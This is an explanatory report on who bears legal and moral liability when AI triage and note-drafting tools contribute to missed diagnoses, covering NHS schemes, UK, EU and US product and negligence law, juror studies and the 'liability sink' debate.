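NHS doctors rarely pay the damages themselves when a patient sues them. NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service, runs one scheme for general practice and another for hospital trusts. The general practice scheme covers claims arising when GPs or their staff triage patients' requests, including appointments requested or booked online, according to NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for General Practice frequently asked questions*. It has covered incidents since April 2019 and includes locums, agency workers and receptionists, none of whom have to join to be covered.

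NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, which the National Commission published on 10 September 2026, the same day as its own report, confirms that the schemes cover care that involves AI. Staff are covered even if they use AI in ways their organisation hasn't approved, as long as they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes don't cover complaints, professional disciplinary proceedings, most inquests or the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence, so the GP in the mole case would need separate cover if the medical regulator opened an investigation.

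The general practice scheme pays for harm caused by an act or omission by the practice or someone working for it. So if the software had booked the woman a routine appointment without anybody reading her request, her lawyers would probably blame the practice's failure to check rather than the software's rating.

NHS Resolution thinks patients are "far more likely" to pursue the NHS organisation that treated them than the company that made the AI. In the mole case, it would cover claims against the practice, the GP, the dermatologist and the hospital. How blame is divided among the four would still matter somewhat, because NHS Resolution charges trusts less if they have fewer and cheaper claims, whereas the general practice scheme is centrally funded. But the amount the NHS could recover from the manufacturer would matter more financially.

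Who is liable for a missed case depends largely on the contract with the supplier. Under the guidance, organisations should require suppliers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree in advance how the NHS can recover the cost of a claim. A practice that signs a supplier's standard terms without reading them may have accepted the risk itself. NHS Resolution also advises organisations to record which version of each tool was in use, and advises staff to note why they followed or overrode a recommendation.

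### The gap in British product law

Product liability would help the patient because she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products however careful they were, with some defences, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. But the Act covers goods, and the Taskforce thinks software supplied on its own is unlikely to count. A skin scanner with built-in AI might be a product, while the same AI on a website probably isn't.

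Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, argues that this shields the companies that make AI and leaves the NHS and private clinicians as the obvious targets. Its *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) calls the position "inequitable" and asks the government to define AI systems as products. Medical Protection has a financial interest in that change, but its description of the current law agrees with the Taskforce's.

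The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out proposals to close the gap. The Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes that "product" should include software and AI, however the customer receives them. Courts could presume a defect where proving one is exceptionally difficult, unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. The final deadline for claims is currently ten years after the manufacturer supplied the product, which could be too short for a slow-growing cancer. For harm that takes years to appear, the deadline would become 25 years. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and they would take effect only if Parliament acted on them.

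Even under a reformed Act, the woman with the mole might not win. She would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and they aren't entitled to expect it to catch every melanoma.

The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* describes "persistent uncertainty" about who is responsible when decisions influenced by AI cause harm. According to HTN, the National Commission later recommended that the health department bring organisations together to make sure patients can get redress for substandard care. The Commission didn't specify a new compensation scheme.

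### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will treat software and AI systems as products throughout the EU, whether or not they come inside a physical device. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. A correction made that date one day earlier than in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, which can include a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

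Suppose the woman lives in Lisbon and her practice installs its triage software in January 2027. If she sues the manufacturer, she must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Two sets of rules make her case easier to prove.

The first lets the court order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. That evidence could include the manufacturer's test results on skin problems and the log of her request. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

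The second set of rules allows the court to presume what she can't prove. It must presume that the software was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered
- the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

The second of these could matter a lot for AI because, under the directive's introductory text, a missing log is a breach if the law required the product to keep one. The court must also presume causation if the defect is proven and the damage is of a kind such a defect typically causes. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

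Under the directive, a manufacturer can't pay the patient less because a third party, such as the GP, also contributed to the harm. It has to compensate her in full and can then pursue the GP's side under national law. This is close to the English position, except that the patient doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless.

The directive doesn't change claims against the practice, the GP or the hospital, which still depend on each country's own law. The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it. In July 2026 the ethics councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy published a joint opinion, *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (Comité de Bioética de España, 2026). It discusses each country's liability model separately and considers a "liability sandbox" for AI in healthcare.

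#### How far countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many started late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that about a third had published draft bills by June. Hungary had already adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. These counts date from the summer, so other countries may have finished since. Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast could therefore soon have a claim against a software company that a patient in Liverpool would not have.

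If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to use existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows. The European Justice Forum, which represents business groups, wants the Commission to issue guidance on the presumptions, and business leaders at a meeting in March warned that differing national versions could increase litigation.

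### The United States

American malpractice law also requires a duty, a breach, causation and harm, but the details vary by state. Some states judge a doctor mainly by what other doctors customarily do, and others by what a reasonable doctor would do. The patient normally needs an expert witness to establish the standard of care. Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare*, a guide for the public, expects courts to treat AI as part of the clinical process and to ask whether the doctor's reliance on it was reasonable. A doctor who deferred to the AI without proper scrutiny could still be negligent.

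Many US states, unlike England, allow damages in proportion to the chance lost, so a patient whose chance of survival fell from 45% to 5% could receive some compensation.

A manufacturer would probably rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under this doctrine, the manufacturer must adequately warn the doctor of the risks, and the doctor then decides what to tell the patient. In the mole case, the manufacturer would argue that it had told the practice about the software's limits and that the GP made the decision.

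One weakness of the doctrine here is that it protects only a manufacturer that gave adequate warnings. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case that the Taskforce cites, the maker of a breast implant couldn't use the doctrine as a defence because it hadn't properly warned the surgeon about the risk of rupture. Similarly, a GP who is told only that "AI can make mistakes" hasn't been warned that the summaries tend to leave out changes in colour.

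The argument also requires a doctor between the software and the patient, and there would have been none if the software had told the patient directly to wait. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), where a company had advertised a contraceptive directly to patients. Most states haven't followed that ruling. Software that patients use alone seems even further from the situation the doctrine was designed for.

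Federal approval can block some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices go through a lighter review that doesn't give the same protection, and exempt decision-support software goes through neither.

Few decided cases test any of this. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) searched for American court decisions about physical injuries involving software and found 51. Some came from outside healthcare, and few involved modern AI. Many disputes settle before a court gives its reasons, so the small number of decisions doesn't show that injuries are rare.

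A pending California case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, could clarify what legal duties chatbot developers have to their users. The claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI should have built in better protection for vulnerable users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told the user more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

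Juries decide many of the American malpractice cases that go to trial, so ordinary people's reactions to AI affect a doctor's risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving advice from an AI. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants were more lenient towards doctors who followed its advice than towards those who rejected it. They did not show similar leniency towards doctors who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care.

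In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults an account of a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If the AI had spotted the brain bleed, 73% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 50% if the AI had missed it too, and 56% if the radiologist hadn't used AI. The results for lung cancer followed the same pattern. Participants tended to be more forgiving if they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

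The GP in the mole case agreed with the software, and both were wrong. In this experiment, the radiologist was at most slightly less likely to be held liable when the AI made the same mistake than when no AI was used. If the software had rated the mole as urgent and the GP had overruled it, a jury would probably have been much harsher. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept every urgent flag, even though many are false alarms.

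These participants read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate before they decide. The results also can't be applied directly to England, where a judge without a jury decides almost every clinical negligence case. The judge has to apply the Bolam test and give reasons, so the GP's lawyers could at least insist that the court consider how often the software's urgent flags were wrong.

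## Whether the clinician who signs off should carry the blame

A clinician can carry the blame for a missed case without paying any of the damages. NHS Resolution would cover the claim against the GP in the mole case, but the GP would still have to live with the harm to the patient and might face an investigation by the medical regulator. People disagree about whether that would be fair. The GP accepted the "routine" rating without reading the patient's own words. But the GP hadn't written the misleading summary, and may have had no say in which software the practice bought or how many requests one doctor should handle.

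### The case for one accountable clinician

The traditional view is that whoever signs off a decision answers for it. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American regulators, said in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A speaker on an American Medical Association (AMA) panel, convened by the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, said doctors should understand that "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The speaker also wanted developers to be required to disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do.

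There are good reasons to blame the clinician who signs off. A harmed patient needs someone to explain what happened, and her GP is easier to find than the engineers who set the software's cut-off. Software can't weigh what a particular patient would want, apologise or lose a medical licence. The risk of blame also gives reviewers a reason to check the ratings, since a doctor who could never be at fault for accepting a wrong one might stop reading the requests.

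Many clinicians accept this. In early 2026 the National Commission held discussions with 117 people from 31 healthcare organisations, who expected clinicians to remain professionally accountable. They saw legal liability as a separate question and found it much less clear.

But the person who has to explain an error isn't necessarily at fault. In England, care providers, including GP practices, already have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell a patient about a serious safety incident and apologise, even if nobody was careless.

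The principle that doctors can't delegate their judgment is also less strict when they delegate to people. Under GMC guidance, a doctor who delegates care to a colleague answers for the decision to delegate and for taking steps to keep the patient safe, but not for everything the colleague then does. If the same rule applied to software, a doctor would answer for trusting a tool without good reason, but not for each of its mistakes. The doctor may not even have made the decision to trust it. The American regulators were describing a doctor who chooses to use AI, whereas a salaried GP on the triage rota uses whatever the practice has bought.

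### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, object that the usual model of AI support reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the machine while leaving them legally accountable for the decision. The clinician then becomes a liability sink, bearing the legal blame for the system's failures without the means to prevent them, because they have too little understanding of how the software reached its recommendation and too little practical control over it.

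Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, had earlier described "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots made fatal mistakes. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that height and then returned control to them at the hardest moment.

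Nothing alerts a triage doctor to a dangerous request, which is easy to miss because it looks like the hundreds of harmless ones around it. People can easily condemn the doctor afterwards, because anyone who rereads that request on its own will notice the word "bigger".

Both arguments assume, as Aristotle did, that blame requires control and knowledge. He excused people who acted under compulsion or through ignorance that wasn't their fault. Few people would dispute this premise, but it is harder to decide how much control and knowledge a clinician must have to deserve blame.

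A GP needs to know how often a tool is wrong and for which patients, but doesn't need to know how the software works. GPs act on blood tests every day without knowing how the laboratory's machines work. If the laboratory reports a wrong potassium level, nobody blames the GP for acting on it unless the number was implausible.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an AI rating is more like a laboratory result, which a doctor may normally rely on, or like a suggestion from a junior colleague, which a doctor has to check. Manufacturers who call their products "decision support" put them in the second group, and so make checking the clinician's job. At a roundtable at the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2026, lawyers, regulators and medical defence organisations noted that this description, together with the contracts providers sign, helps push liability onto clinicians.

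Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a bind for doctors. A doctor who rejects good AI advice may face a negligence claim, and one who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for a claim. The bind is real, but GPs already run the same two risks when they take or reject a colleague's advice.

Medical Protection gives two invented cases. In one, software recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a 69-year-old woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP follows the recommendation, and a week later she needs surgery for a bleed in the gut. In the other, software misses a lung cancer on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist who feels reassured by the result misses it too. Medical Protection thinks the developer should share liability in both cases, but it doesn't ask for the doctors to escape it.

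Neither doctor is a very clear example of a liability sink. The woman had reported her stomach illness, which can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the radiologist could see the whole X-ray. A triage doctor who sees only "Mole on calf, no bleeding" has a much better excuse.

Medical Protection expects doctors would use AI more readily and developers would make it safer if the law treated AI systems as products. It says holding whoever has control responsible has raised standards in aviation, medicines and medical devices. That is plausible, but those industries also have strict licensing, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from liability.

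Medical Protection, which defends more than 300,000 healthcare professionals, helped to fund the work of Lawton and colleagues. The Pharmacists' Defence Association also represents the people it wants to protect. It applied the phrase "liability sinks" to pharmacists in October, according to *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists' Defence Association* (Bone, 2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but its spread isn't evidence that clinicians are already taking the blame for AI. Medical Protection itself says it may take years to learn how many claims the current growth in AI will cause.

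### Dividing responsibility by control

A third approach is to make each party answer for the risks it is best placed to reduce. For the mole case and others like it, that might look like this:

| Risk | Who can best reduce it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a key symptom | The manufacturer | Testing its summaries and warning practices about known omissions |
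| The reviewer has too little time | The practice, within the funding and rules the health service sets | Matching the number of reviewers to the number of requests |
| The patient's words on the screen contradict the rating | The reviewer | Reading them and changing the rating |
| The referral letter repeats a mistake | The GP who signs it | Checking it against what the patient said |
| A photo is too blurred to judge | The specialist service | Asking for another one before setting the priority |

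The best argument for this approach is that it puts pressure on the manufacturer, which could fix unreliable summaries once, whereas reviewers have to make up for them every time. If every clinical request that English practices received online in July 2026 had come with an unreliable summary, and each had taken reviewers one extra minute, the additional work would have taken about 100,000 hours of staff time that month.

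Versions of this idea have wide support. HSSIB backs shared responsibility as long as the lines of accountability are clear. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AMA framework that splits responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems.

*Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the AMA also tells doctors their judgment remains fundamental. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. These positions are consistent if the protection covers only faults the doctor couldn't have caught. A law that also protected a doctor who ignored a plain warning on the screen would again separate responsibility from control.

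Contracts can do the same in the manufacturer's favour. The AMA's framework criticises indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the supplier's losses if a patient sues. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Medical Protection that some AI suppliers limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. A small practice has little power to negotiate such terms, so dividing responsibility according to control would probably require limits on what suppliers can put in a contract.

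#### The problem of many hands

The main objection to sharing responsibility is that no one may end up being held responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a clearly wrong outcome, each contribution can look too small or too innocent to blame. In the mole case, where the patient's cancer had spread, the dermatologist could truthfully say that they relied on the GP's letter, the GP that they relied on the software's summary, and the manufacturer that it relied on the GP's check.

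Part of the answer is to judge each party on its own duties instead of assigning it a percentage of the blame. A manufacturer that never tested its summaries on skin problems has failed completely at its own task, however badly the GP did afterwards, and calling it "40% responsible" would obscure this.

Someone also has to be responsible for the gaps between the tasks. In the early steps, the practice is the natural choice, because it has a relationship with the patient and decides how the software fits into its work. It could be required to give her a full explanation without making her wait while it argues with the manufacturer and the hospital about fault. This would keep the strongest part of the traditional view, that the patient has a single place to go, without assuming that the clinician who signed off was to blame.

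Sometimes nobody will be to blame. Even software that works as described misses some urgent cases, and a careful reviewer will miss some of those. The patient still deserves an explanation, and arguably compensation, but it would be wrong to blame someone who was not at fault in order to provide them.

### What the public, professionals and manufacturers want

In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026 with 761 responses, the National Commission asked where liability should lie when a patient comes to harm. Some respondents named the professional who uses the AI, some the provider that deploys it and some the manufacturer (MHRA, 2026). The question was open-ended, and the published summary doesn't give the number who took each position. There was strong agreement that accountability shouldn't rest with a single person or institution, and that the rules need to be clearer.

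Respondents differed more about the current law. Among patients and the public, 75% called it unfit for AI, compared with 50% of healthcare professionals and 49% of providers. In industry, 62% thought it worked in most cases but left some uncertainty, and 14% thought it was sufficient. Companies have less reason to complain because of the gap in British product law. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't show what the wider public thinks.

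Manufacturers don't generally argue that clinicians should take all the blame. One industry organisation told the Commission that responsibility should depend on "who controls what across the AI lifecycle". In February, eight organisations, mostly companies working in healthcare AI, met at the trade body techUK and worried that clinicians could become liability sinks. But they preferred guidance to new legislation on where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins. Guidance would be quicker, but it can't give a patient a claim that the law doesn't allow.

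Some companies present the clinician's signature as a safeguard. One is Accurx, which makes software that drafts consultation notes. According to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx said that clinicians review and sign off every note and that the company also checks a random sample each month. The monthly check makes the arrangement fairer, because the company doesn't rely only on doctors to find its errors.

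The public wants humans to check AI's work, but that doesn't mean it wants those humans to take the blame for errors. In March and April 2026, the Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos ran workshops with 75 people in three places in England and Wales. Healthcare Management reports that the Foundation found people open to AI in healthcare if the tools are accurate, humans oversee them meaningfully, regulation is proportionate to the risk and no group gets worse care. In a separate survey of 2,214 British adults, triage and prioritisation were consistently among the least acceptable uses of AI, and every use became less acceptable without human oversight.

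If a reviewer has two minutes and catches few errors, the public isn't getting the oversight it asked for, and punishing the reviewer afterwards doesn't provide it. The charity National Voices used AI triage as one example in workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. Participants gave higher priority to accountability for harm than to technical explanations of how the AI works.

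According to Medical Protection, the National AI Commission's final report recognises the liability-sink risk and says that professionals shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection welcomed this but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on product liability law. The complaint is reasonable, because commissioners had already agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI, according to the minutes of their second meeting. The omission matters less now that the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product.

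### When a signature is a fair basis for blame

It is fair to blame someone for signing off an error only if they had a real chance to catch it. That takes access to the patient's own words, enough time to read them, knowledge of how the tool fails and the power to overrule it. The people who sign off one patient's case differ a lot on all four:

| Condition | GP sorting online requests | GP seeing the patient | Specialist reading the letter |
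|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own words | On the screen, a click away or missing, depending on the product | Yes, and the GP can ask for more | Only what the GP passes on |
| Time | About two minutes at a busy practice | Enough for questions and a basic examination | Varies, but the patient isn't there to ask |
| Knowledge of the tool's failures | Usually little, because suppliers publish few error rates | Usually little, but the GP depends on the tool less | May not know that AI was involved |
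| Power to overrule | Yes, if there are urgent appointments left | Yes | Can change the priority, but can't correct what the letter hides |

#### The family doctor

How much blame a GP deserves for signing off can therefore vary from one signature to the next. Suppose the man with tightness on the stairs reaches the consultation with a "routine" label, and the GP never asks what brings the tightness on. All the conditions that matter are met, so the software's mistake does little to excuse the GP. If the same GP had approved the label that morning as one of 300, from a summary that left out the tightness, most of the blame would belong elsewhere.

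A clinician who could easily have met a condition can't use its absence as an excuse. The GP in the mole case could have opened the original form with one click, but if opening and reading each form takes an extra minute, doing so for 300 requests adds five hours to the day. Whether the GP should have opened the form depends on the workload and on whether anything about this request stood out. A request about a mole with a photo attached probably did, because a reviewer who knows the referral guidance would want to know whether the mole had changed.

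Blame can also depend on luck. Two GPs may skim summaries in the same way, but only one of them has a patient with melanoma that day. Skimming is still a fault, however common, if the GP could have read more carefully, just as speeding is a fault even when the driver doesn't hit anyone. The case for blame is weaker when most competent people given the same task would have made the same mistake, as the low catch rates in experiments with wrong AI advice suggest. Punishing one GP would then do little for the next patient, because the replacement would have the same software and workload.

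When a condition is missing, the blame should move to whoever could have supplied it. If the software hides the patient's words, the manufacturer should carry the blame, and so should the practice if it knew about this and bought the product anyway. A manufacturer that doesn't warn practices about a known fault can't fairly blame the GP for failing to look for it. A reviewer who upgrades a request but finds no urgent appointments left has done what signing off requires.

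Many English GPs are partners, which means they own and run the practice. A locum who arrives for one day can complain about the conditions they review under, but a partner who chose the software and drew up the rota can't, at least to the extent that they had a choice. National rules require partners to keep the online form open all day, and their funding limits how many doctors they can hire, so some of the responsibility for a two-minute review lies with NHS England and the government.

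Employed doctors still have some responsibility for poor conditions. The GMC expects doctors to raise concerns about systems that put patients at risk, so a GP who knows that reviews are too short to be safe shouldn't keep approving ratings without saying so. If the GP warns the practice and nothing changes, the practice has much less excuse than the GP.

#### The specialist who sees only a letter

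If the drafting software invents "no family history of heart disease" in the man's referral letter, it would be unfair to blame the heart specialist for believing it. It is fairer to blame the GP, who heard what the man said and signed the letter. The manufacturer should share the blame if it knew that its software tended to make this kind of mistake.

A specialist can still be at fault for what the letter does show. The dermatologist in the mole case had an unusable photo and could have asked for another. Rejecting a referral carries more responsibility than leaving it where it is in the queue. A specialist who returns a referral with advice, without enough information to support that advice, makes a new decision and should answer for it even if there were mistakes at every earlier step.

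Specialists would have a better chance of catching errors if every referral included the patient's original words and marked which parts of the letter were drafted by software. It would also be fairer to blame them for the errors they miss, but only if they have time to read what arrives. A GP who attaches the whole clinical record has technically given the specialist everything. But if the father's heart attack is on page 60 and the specialist has three minutes to read, attaching the record shifts blame to the specialist and does little to protect the patient.
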